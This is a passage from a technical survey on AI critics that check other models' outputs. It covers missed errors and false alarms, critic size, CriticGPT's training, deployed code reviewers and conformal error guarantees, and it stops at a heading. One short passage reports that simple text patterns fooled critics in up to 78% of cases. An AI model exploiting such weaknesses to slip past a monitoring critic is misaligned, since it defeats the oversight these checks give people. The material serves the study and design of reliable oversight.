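The 4B critic was at most two points behind the 14B one, while the 0.6B critic was far worse. Reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on a test of what pronouns refer to, but 8 of the 13 critics tested with and without reasoning did better on maths without it.

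These figures overstate how good small critics are. The critics were shown the known answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers, which the researchers already had a program to do. Most solutions were also correct. On one set of school maths problems, the two generators solved 95% and 82%, so a critic that accepted everything would have been right 89% of the time. The test included no critic above 14B, so it doesn't show how much more accurate a larger one would be.

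### Judging without the answer

Zhou and colleagues tested critics without giving them the correct answers. They used 14 open models of 2B to 72B parameters, plus GPT-4o. Every model solved problems and judged solutions from all 15 models. The test covered 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in natural-language reasoning. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the critics judged eight of those attempts, half of them correct where possible. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

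Critics rejected fewer correct answers on easier problems, but their recall showed no consistent trend with difficulty. This is probably because critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up matching with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob can choose are the colour Alice moved. A 3B model got this right, but GPT-4o, as the critic, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false alarms contained a mistake in its own solution.

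This way of judging can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer, and it will accept a wrong answer whenever the generator picked the same option. If the generator's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the critic will have a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Flipping a coin would give 50% for both.

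### Errors from stronger generators

As generators got stronger, critics accepted a slightly larger share of their correct answers and a much larger share of their wrong ones, so the main effect was lower recall. Zhou and colleagues measured recall only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the drop can't be explained by strong generators failing only on the hardest problems.

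Weak generators often make errors that a reader can spot without solving the problem. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It correctly stated that one case gives an odd sum, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. Stronger generators more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers became less common as generators improved, across nearly 99,000 wrong answers.

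In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report a fall in recall from 68% to 17% without naming the critic. Those figures also come from this study, and the critic was Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model in the main experiment. Its recall was 68% on maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 17% on those from Qwen3-32B, so the fall is not specific to small critics. Gupta and Joshi attribute the rise in false alarms, from 0.6% on the easiest problems to 49% on the hardest, to the same critic, but those figures probably describe GPT-4o, whose verdicts the researchers used for that analysis.

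Some of the fall in recall may come from similarity between models. Lu and colleagues found that critics accept more wrong answers when the solutions resemble their own, and Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. But recall fell for nearly all of the 15 critics, and it also fell in further tests with two reasoning models and a 235B model.

Two other papers report similar results. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. As a critic, Claude Sonnet 4 called most steps correct, whichever model had written them. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. It recommends a critic at least as strong as the generator, because GPT-4o-mini was less useful for judging queries by the stronger GPT-4.1-mini.

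### Upgrading the generator but not the critic

Suppose a team replaces its generator with a better model but keeps the same small critic. The old generator gets 40% of 1,000 outputs wrong, and the new one gets 20%. The critic's recall falls from 68% to 17%, as in the maths test, and its false-alarm rate stays at 10%.

| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 400 | 200 |
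| Faulty outputs caught | 272 | 34 |
| Faulty outputs missed | 128 | 166 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Precision | 82% | 30% |
| Share faulty among passed outputs | 19% | 19% |

The new generator makes half as many errors, but more faulty outputs get past the critic. With these recall figures, the upgrade would have to remove more than 61% of errors to reduce the number that get through. The critic's flags also become much less reliable, so if a team blocked every flagged output, most of the outputs it discarded would now be correct.

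The real change could be smaller, because an ordinary mix of problems differs from the experiment's matched set. But the team can't assume the old miss rate still applies, even if the critic and its prompt haven't changed.

### Where a larger critic stops helping

Across all problems, models that were better at solving them were also better at judging answers to them. Zhou and colleagues measured judging by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct answers accepted. A critic that guesses scores 0.5. The relationship between solving and judging was strongest on problems of medium difficulty.

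On hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as critics. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. A team that picks a critic by its maths score could therefore pay for solving ability that doesn't improve its judgements, or overlook an important difference in judgement between models with similar scores.

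The researchers also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters for a generator's answers, measuring how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the generator's answers overall. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest and hardest problems and when the generator was strong, but in those cases neither critic raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. On reasoning problems answered by the strongest generator, both critics caught fewer than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

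A small critic can therefore match a large one because both are failing. If the two perform equally well, a team should check that either of them is better than no critic before choosing the cheaper one.

A team that can afford only limited use of a large model may do better to use it as the critic. On 181 maths problems, GPT-4o alone solved 95.2%, using an average of 482 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, while Qwen3-4B alone solved 93.8%. When GPT-4o judged Qwen3-4B's answers, 95.4% of the accepted ones were right, and GPT-4o used only 193 tokens for each. The gain in accuracy is small, but GPT-4o used 60% fewer tokens.

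### Flagging nearly everything or almost nothing

Small critics with similar overall scores can make opposite mistakes. A test on hospital incident reports shows this, although it did not involve judging other models' work. Minnesota requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of adverse event. For *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026; not the Han who analysed series of gates) generated 5,074 fictional incident reports and left a decisive fact out of 1,362 of them. Models could ask for more information before deciding whether an event was reportable, which amounts to flagging the report as incomplete.

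The table gives the published recall and precision for six models. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Model | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 86.0% | 5% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.9% | 89.7% | 1% | 79% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.5% | 81.2% | 2% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 18.0% | 60.6% | 4% | 75% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 0.1% | 40.0% | 0.1% | 73% |
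| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3% | 32.0% | 67% | 47% |

Llama 3.1 8B flagged about 72% of all reports. Its precision of 32% was little better than picking reports at random, since 27% of all reports were incomplete. HuatuoGPT-o1 8B flagged about five of the 5,074 reports. Its overall accuracy was almost as high as Mistral Small's, but a model that flagged nothing would also have scored 73%. Llama scores higher than Mistral Small on F1 (46.7% against 27.7%), although it scores lower on accuracy.

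Size doesn't explain the difference between Llama and HuatuoGPT. HuatuoGPT-o1 8B is Llama 3.1 8B with further training on medical reasoning, yet it generated questions about almost none of the reports, while Llama did so for most of them. The 70B version of HuatuoGPT-o1 generated questions about only 22. Han and colleagues suggest that medical training may reward confident answers and discourage questions. The much larger gpt-oss-120b also missed over three-quarters of the incomplete reports.

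The same critic can also lean toward misses on one question and false alarms on another. Mistral Small rarely flagged missing information, but it called 96% of the reportable events reportable, and more than half of the events it called reportable were not. A team needs to measure misses and false alarms separately for each thing it wants the critic to check.

Large critics also differ in this way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on whether agents' work met listed requirements. Their overall scores were similar, but on average only 16% of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was stricter than the other two on coding tasks and often treated optional conditions as compulsory. Separate error rates are therefore still necessary for bigger models, although the strongest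 models in the hospital test did much better on both.

### Small models trained for one check

Training can make up for a critic's small size when the check is narrow. Advani's word-frequency classifier, far smaller than any language model, ranked false reports of success better than the best language model judge. Gupta and Joshi describe similar successes in checking final answers against known ones.

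One small critic is TinyV, a 1.5B model that decides whether a rule-based program was wrong to reject an answer. An audit of 226,000 answers that such programs had rejected found that 38.5% were correct. TinyV sees only the rejected answers, so it mostly has to recognise the same answer written in a different form. When developers used it to score a model's answers during training, the model's results improved by 2.6 to 2.8 points, and each training step took 6% longer.

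TinyV can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance, so this arrangement can only remove false alarms and add misses. TinyV's miss rate therefore matters most, but its developers did not report it.

Greater accuracy on a fixed test may also help little in practice. xVerify, another trained answer checker, was far more accurate than a popular rule-based program on a fixed set of answers. But when the two supplied scores for training, xVerify was better by only 0.8 points. In a separate experiment on code, training with a 4B critic stalled at a score of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a 30B critic.

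Trained critics can also be easy to fool. Simple patterns of text misled critics in up to 78% of cases when the critics wrote out their judgements, whether or not developers had trained them for the task. Critics that only output a score were harder to fool.

### How far the training carries over

A trained critic learns from answers by particular generators, and those generators go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models with 8B to 24B parameters to pick the correct answer from two. Some training sets contained answers from older generators, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult maths problems, while others contained answers from newer generators, which solved 42% to 50%.

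All the critics trained on the weaker generators' answers to the maths problems did worse on the stronger generators' answers, under each of the three training methods. Retraining the critics on the stronger generators' answers improved their results, so part of the drop came from outdated training. Strong generators' errors may also be harder to see.

Critics trained on the newer answers usually performed well on the older ones too. Training first on old answers and then on new ones balanced performance on the two better than training on either alone. A team that upgrades its generator can therefore recover some accuracy by retraining the critic, if it has new examples with reliable labels.

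The critics also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. A test that reuses the training questions with new answers would miss this weakness. Singh and colleagues studied only choices between two answers, so either drop in performance could be larger or smaller for a critic that accepts or rejects one answer at a time.

A critic that is good at one kind of judging may not be good at another. Among the critics that Laddha and colleagues tested on right-or-wrong verdicts, Phi-4, a 14B model, was the most accurate, but it ranked ninth when critics scored conversations from 1 to 5. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with those of much larger models. A version of Phi-4 trained for reasoning ranked first, with a correlation of 0.57.

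### What a small critic can still do

An unreliable verdict can be useful if it doesn't decide the outcome alone. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that generated many answers to a problem and took a vote among them. Only 25% to 39% of the answers its checker approved were right. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote still improved training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding unapproved answers made results worse.

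A small critic's score can also help rank outputs. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, GPT-4o-mini's judgements improved the ranking of GPT-4.1-mini's queries compared with a simpler method that ranked a query higher when repeated attempts produced the same one. The improvement was smaller than it was for queries written by GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model.

A small critic can also serve as a first filter, reading every output so that a large critic reads only the ones it flags. Suppose 5% of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and the large critic costs 20 times as much per output as the small one. The small critic has 95% recall and a 40% false-alarm rate, which would make it useless for blocking. The large critic has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and the two critics' errors are independent.

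| | Large critic alone | Small critic first |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the large critic reads | 10,000 | 4,275 |
| Cost, in small-critic checks | 200,000 | 95,500 |
| Errors caught | 450 | 428 |
| Correct outputs flagged at the end | 950 | 380 |

The filter halves the cost but loses 22 errors that the large critic would have caught. Shared blind spots make a second critic less useful as a safeguard, but they do no extra harm here because the large critic would miss those errors even without the filter.

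The filter depends on very high recall, which neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Mistral Small achieved on the hospital reports. Letting a small critic decide when to pass a case on is also risky. Han and colleagues included 257 reports that the rules did not settle, and models were supposed to mark these as uncertain. When Llama 3.1 8B marked a report as uncertain, it was right 6% of the time, against 5% for a random pick. GPT-5.5 was right 99% of the time, although it found only two-thirds of the 257. For a small critic, using a cut-off tested on labelled examples is safer than relying on the critic to say when it is uncertain.

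Upgrading to a better generator could also make the filter miss more errors. If the small critic's recall fell from 95% to 50% while 5% of outputs were still faulty, 250 errors would never reach the large critic, compared with 25 before. A change this large is easy to detect. In a random sample of 200 outputs that the filter passed, reviewers would expect to find about one error before the upgrade and about eight after it.

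## How can a critic be tuned to miss less or to raise fewer false alarms?

A team can change how readily its critic objects, or make the critic better at telling faulty work from correct work. Lowering the cut-off for objecting catches more errors but also flags more correct outputs. The results one critic can reach at different cut-offs form its trade-off curve. Training, tools, context or more computation can shift the whole curve, so the critic misses fewer errors at the same false-alarm rate. The example below uses 10,000 outputs, 500 of them faulty.

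| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cut-off | 60% | 2% | 300 | 190 | 61% |
| Same critic, low cut-off | 85% | 12% | 425 | 1,140 | 27% |
| Better critic | 85% | 2% | 425 | 190 | 69% |

Higher precision alone doesn't show that a critic has improved. Raising the cut-off in this example lifts precision from 27% to 61%, but the critic then misses 125 more errors.

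### Changing what the critic reports

For a critic that writes comments, the number of comments works like a cut-off. Trębacz and colleagues call it the most basic control on OpenAI's code reviewer. When they tell GPT-5 to report every possible issue, it has high recall but low precision. Asking only for serious bugs that a developer would surely fix raises precision and lowers recall.

Instructions can change a critic's measured recall without changing its ability to find bugs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns about phrases such as "be conservative" and "don't nitpick". Given these instructions, the model may investigate the code just as thoroughly but leave out bugs that seem too minor to report. Earlier models followed such instructions less faithfully, so a team that upgrades its critic and keeps the old prompt may see recall fall. Anthropic suggests stating a concrete standard,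 such as reporting any bug that could make a test fail. Alternatively, the critic can report every finding with a confidence and severity rating, and a separate step can filter the list.

CodeRabbit, which sells a code reviewer, tentatively blamed this effect when Opus 4.8 reported 29 critical findings in its tests, down from 35. But minor findings and nitpicks roughly doubled in the same tests, and an instruction to report only serious issues doesn't easily explain that increase.

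Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company tuned its AI reviewer to make few comments. Its first attempt, which gave a model the changed code and a simple prompt, produced many vague suggestions and invented errors. The later version gives each specialised critic a list of things not to flag, such as theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions, and a coordinating model drops speculative findings. In one month the reviewer made 159,103 findings in 131,246 reviews, or about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare does not report how many findings about real bugs the filtering removed.

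A separate filter can also check each comment before anyone reads it. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code reviewer built at Alibaba in which a second model tries to refute each comment using only the changed code. It does not see the first model's exploration of the repository, which might bias it towards agreeing. With Claude Opus 4.6, the whole system had an F1 of 25.1%, compared with 11.6% for the same model in Claude Code. F1 can rise even when recall falls, if precision rises enough, so this result does not show that the system caught more bugs.

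Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that such filters can raise precision while deleting real findings, and no one notices because the deleted findings never appear in the results. The filter's own prompt includes a warning that a wrong comment wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, while deleting a correct one hides a real problem from everyone. Yet Kwon notes that the filter keeps no list of what it deletes. With such a list, a team could check a sample and estimate how much the filter lowers recall.

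### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT, the 2024 model that caught the "/safedir" bug, is an early example of shifting the curve through training. OpenAI built it to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Further training then steers the first model towards answers the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook bugs, this process rewards buggy code.

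For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues made most of their training data by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth came from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each critique

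- caught the inserted bug,
- missed any clear and severe problem,
- contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and
- was concise.

The contractor also gave each critique an overall rating. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored highly. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

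### Searching for a longer or a safer critique

CriticGPT's usual version also searched among many possible critiques. The search forces the model to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It samples four critiques, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and samples four extensions of each. After three rounds of extensions, it has $4 + 3 \times 8 = 28$ critiques. It returns the one with the highest value of

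$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the search favours length. Suppose a critique with two quoted passages has a reward score of 3.0, and one with five has a score of 2.1. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the short critique wins by 3.2 to 2.6. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the long one wins by 4.6 to 4.0.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. Changing $\lambda$ therefore adjusts CriticGPT's tradeoff between catching bugs and raising false alarms, without retraining. This tradeoff was better than ChatGPT's. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but could not make them very precise. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

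### People working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons on ChatGPT's own bugs, which a person had already caught and which were easier for people to find.

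Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people alone. At the same level of comprehensiveness, the teams raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT could at any search setting, mainly because people removed bad comments.

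Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people in 60% of comparisons, and preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone about as often. Adding a person may therefore do little to improve critiques overall. It helps more where an invented bug does harm, for example by misleading a rater. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

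The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the ratings of answers rated flawless by that much only 6% of the time. CriticGPT's output determined which answers people reviewed and also influenced their judgments, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Some of the 24% may also be false alarms that the reviewers believed.

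In one experiment, an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. The team had sampled many solutions to find pairs this difficult, but used only one critique per solution. CriticGPT's main tests also used short pieces of code, with no other files for the critic to consult.

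### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

In 2025, OpenAI deployed a reviewer that could search a whole repository and run code. Trębacz and colleagues wanted it to make a comment only if the expected benefit exceeded the expected cost, and their formula for a comment's value amounts to

$$p\,s - v - (1-p)\,w$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $s$ is the harm a correct comment prevents, $v$ is the effort of having a person check it, and $w$ is the further harm a wrong comment does. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10.

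| Comment | Chance it is correct | Minutes saved if correct | Expected value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in a private notebook | 95% | 5 | −0.75 |
| Probable ordinary bug | 80% | 60 | +41 |
| Doubtful ordinary bug | 15% | 60 | −4.5 |
| Doubtful severe bug | 15% | 3,000 | +436.5 |

The comment about the typo is almost certainly correct but not worth reading, while the warning about a severe bug is worth reading even though it is probably wrong. A comment is worth making when

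$$p > \frac{v + w}{s + w}$$

With these costs, the threshold is 21% for the ordinary bug and 0.5% for the severe one. The threshold follows the same logic as the earlier rule for passing, blocking or reviewing an output, but applies to single comments.

The OpenAI team nevertheless put precision before recall. It argued that people bypass slow or noisy safeguards, and that a reviewer catches nothing if nobody reads its comments. Mahmud reached a similar view from hardware tests, calling false rejection the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable. In the formula, lost trust belongs in $w$ because each false alarm makes a reader less likely to check the next comment, even if it is correct. The case for precision depends heavily on this loss of trust, which is hard to measure.

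### What repository access added

A critic that sees only the changed lines cannot tell how the rest of the program uses them. Suppose a change makes a function return nothing when a search fails. That is harmless if every caller checks for an empty result, and a bug if one caller doesn't. The critic must either guess or stay silent, so it will raise false alarms in some cases and miss bugs in others. With access to the repository, it can look up the callers, and if it can also run the code, it can test whether any of them fail.

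With a default prompt and only the changed lines of code, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it access to the repository and the ability to run code improved both recall and precision. Training for code review then made comments less likely to be incorrect or unimportant, as judged by human evaluators on recent changes to open-source projects. Users can still adjust the trained reviewer's balance between missed problems and false alarms with instructions that range from reporting only critical problems it is certain about to sharing as many findings as possible.

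### Why a code change does not confirm a comment

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments, but this figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision. Authors may leave a correct comment for later or decide that the fix isn't worth the effort. They may also make a harmless but unnecessary change because it is quicker than arguing, especially when a coding agent can write it.

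The same share of comments can lead to changes at very different levels of precision. If 80% of comments were correct, and authors acted on 62% of the correct ones and 15% of the wrong ones, about 53% of all comments would lead to a change. The share would also be about 53% if only half of the comments were correct and authors acted on 90% of the correct ones and 15% of the wrong ones.

Judging comments directly is also difficult. Trębacz and colleagues hired experienced engineers to do it, but the engineers struggled to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. Even on her own code, Trębacz has several times dismissed a comment, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right.

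How often comments lead to code changes can still help to compare groups of comments, if authors treat the groups alike. Authors acted on 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% of those on human-written changes. The reviewer may be less precise on Codex's code, or people may care less about polishing code they didn't write.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. Engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it, so this isn't a false-discovery rate either. Neither company's figure covers the bugs that its reviewer missed.

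### More computation

OpenAI's team varied how much computation its reviewer could use and measured recall on serious issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer caught a large share of them with a small fraction of the computation the generator used to write the code. Extra computation mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. When the team reduced the computation, recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. These results probably overstate recall on bugs in general, because a similar model had already found every issue in the test.

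Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested the effect of computation on newer models that could run code. Three Claude models reviewed 90 patches written by agents for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Critic | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Cost per review, low to high effort |
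|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 6% | 47% / 6% | 45% / 6% | $0.044 to $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 6% | 60% / 9% | 49% / 9% | $0.023 to $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 6% | 64% / 20% | 51% / 11% | $0.002 to $0.008 |

At medium effort, Opus caught 11 more wrong patches than at low effort with no more false alarms, and each extra catch cost $0.41. High effort caught only one more than medium, at a cost of $2.30. For Haiku, going from low to medium effort mostly traded fewer misses for more false alarms, but going from medium to high reduced both.

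These critics missed far more than most of the hardware and Python critics described earlier. The ordinary tests had already removed patches with obvious faults. The critics were also prompted to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

It may have been reasonable to accept some of the missed patches, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the strict test may check something the task did not ask for. Without those 32, too few wrong patches remain to confirm that high effort beats low effort for any of the models.

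A critic can also use computation to criticise and revise its own review. In *CR-Bench* (2026), this raised recall, the share of known defects detected, but added noise, most of all in small models such as GPT-5-mini. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that it raised both recall and the share of useful comments for all four models they tested. Recall rose by 7 to 13 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, depending on which model judged the comments, and by 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.2, a gain small enough to be chance. Because the results on noise conflict, a team should measure both missed defects and false alarms before adding a self-critique step. For critics that give only a verdict, writing the reasoning first takes less computation, and it helped several of the hardware critics.

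### Critics that score training

Developers also use critics to score a generator's answers during training. Trębacz and colleagues tune these critics to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms, because no person has to read the objections. The reviewer that comments on people's code is tuned the opposite way. In training, a false alarm gives a correct answer too low a score, while a miss rewards an error and can make the generator repeat it.

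A training critic can also receive extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer often has to work with incomplete requirements and conventions it doesn't know, so if it is strict, it flags deliberate choices as faults. Using one critic for both training and review could harm both. A generator that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may write overly cautious or stylised code.

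False alarms still harm training, since results improved when TinyV was used to recover wrongly rejected answers. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed errors and false alarms would be best for RLHF, because testing each setting would have required separate data collection and a separate training run.

### When precision should come first

To test the rule "precision first" with the times used above, suppose a critic reviews 10,000 code changes. A cautious setting has 40% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and a broad setting has 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. Each flag is one comment that takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. The last two columns give the net time saved.

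| Faulty changes | Time saved per bug caught | Cautious setting | Broad setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, ordinary | 1 hour | 160 hours | 83 hours |
| 50, severe | 50 hours | 973 hours | 1,498 hours |
| 10, severe | 50 hours | 175 hours | 100 hours |

For ordinary bugs, the cautious setting saves more time, which supports OpenAI's choice for a reviewer that advises busy developers. For 50 severe bugs, the broad setting is better, although only about 3% of its comments are correct. With only ten severe bugs, the broad setting is better only if each one would otherwise take more than about 75 hours to deal with, as a security hole or lost customer data easily could.

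These figures assume that people check every comment. In the case with 50 severe bugs, the cautious setting becomes better again if the broad setting's false alarms lead people to ignore more than about 35% of its comments. High recall is therefore useful only when someone has the time and the duty to check the flags.

Measuring only the quality of a critic's comments can hide how many defects it misses. Pereira and colleagues tested code review systems on 174 code changes, each with a known defect. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third of all defects and nearly half of the severe ones.

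A team can also use different settings for different work. Cloudflare's reviewer is set to favour approval, but any change to security-sensitive files, however small, gets the full set of critics. For security audits, Cloudflare uses some agents to search widely for ways to attack the code, others to try to disprove each finding, and a fresh agent to check the findings that remain. Anthropic also checks its reviewer's candidate findings against how the code actually behaves before posting them. Searching broadly and then checking the results can give people a short list without limiting the search to obvious bugs, if the checks don't discard too many real findings.

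The best setting also depends on how the critic's comments are used. If a coding agent applies every comment automatically, a false alarm takes none of a person's time but may lead the agent to break working code. Imbue (2026) tested for this damage by running a review and a fix on patches that already passed all their tests. A low false-alarm rate is still valuable when an agent applies the comments, unless the agent must first confirm each bug, for example with a failing test.

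## Can a critic be given a guaranteed error rate?

In selective judgement, a team uses a critic's verdict only when the critic's confidence is above a threshold, and sends every other output to a person, a stronger model or an external check. With a labelled sample, the team can choose a threshold that very probably keeps the error rate of the verdicts it uses below a target. Many methods for doing this are called conformal risk control.

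An accepted verdict is one the team uses, whether it passes the output or flags it. Coverage is the share of outputs that get an accepted verdict. If the team accepts the critic's verdicts on 600 of 1,000 outputs, coverage is 60%, and someone else has to judge the other 400.

### Choosing the threshold

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect a random sample of the outputs the critic will judge, and label each one faulty or correct using people or an external check.
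2. Run the critic on the sample and record each verdict and its confidence.
3. At each candidate threshold, count the accepted verdicts and the wrong ones among them.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate, which is the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
5. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is below the target, and keep it fixed in use.

In the following example, a team has 1,000 labelled outputs, a target of 5% and 95% confidence.

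| Confidence threshold | Accepted verdicts | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 9 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 33 | 4.4% | 5.8% |

The team should choose 0.90, which gives 60% coverage. At 0.80 the observed error is also below 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 5.8%.

For $n$ accepted verdicts with $w$ errors, the bound is the largest error rate $R$ at which $w$ or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

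$$\sup\{R : \Pr[\text{Bin}(n,R) \le w] \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The critic's confidence scores don't need to be calibrated, but if they rank verdicts badly, the procedure accepts fewer verdicts.

### How many labels a bound needs

With no errors among $n$ accepted verdicts, the bound simplifies to $1-\delta^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. So 300 accepted verdicts without an error support a bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 without an error. One error among the 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

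Only accepted verdicts count towards these numbers. At 60% coverage, a team must label about 500 outputs to get 300 accepted verdicts, and 5,000 to get 3,000. It should also plan for some errors, because even a critic with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no mistakes in 300 verdicts.

### Trying many thresholds

If a team tries many thresholds, one may look good by luck. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each bound must hold with 99.95% confidence. At that level, 300 verdicts without an error support a bound of only 2.5%, and a bound of 1% needs about 760 error-free verdicts.

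Fixed-sequence testing avoids this drawback. The team lists the thresholds in advance, tests them from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The strictest threshold must accept enough verdicts to pass its test. With only 20, the upper bound on the error rate is 14% even if all 20 are right, so a search with a 5% target would stop at the first test.

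Researchers disagree about whether this method requires error rates to fall as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, treat this as a key assumption and show that GPT-4's confidence sometimes violates it. They train a small network to rank verdicts that people agree with above verdicts that people dispute. But Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, points out that the guarantee does not need the assumption if the search stops at the first failure. A poor ranking then reduces coverage, because the search may stop before it reaches a looser threshold that would have been safe.

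The ranking gets worse when a judge must pick the best of many responses. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a looser threshold gave higher agreement with people than a stricter one. For a 72B model judging summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with 20. Making a shortlist and then choosing from it largely fixed the problem, although the combined guarantee needs an extra assumption about how the two steps interact.

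### Handing over from cheap to strong judges

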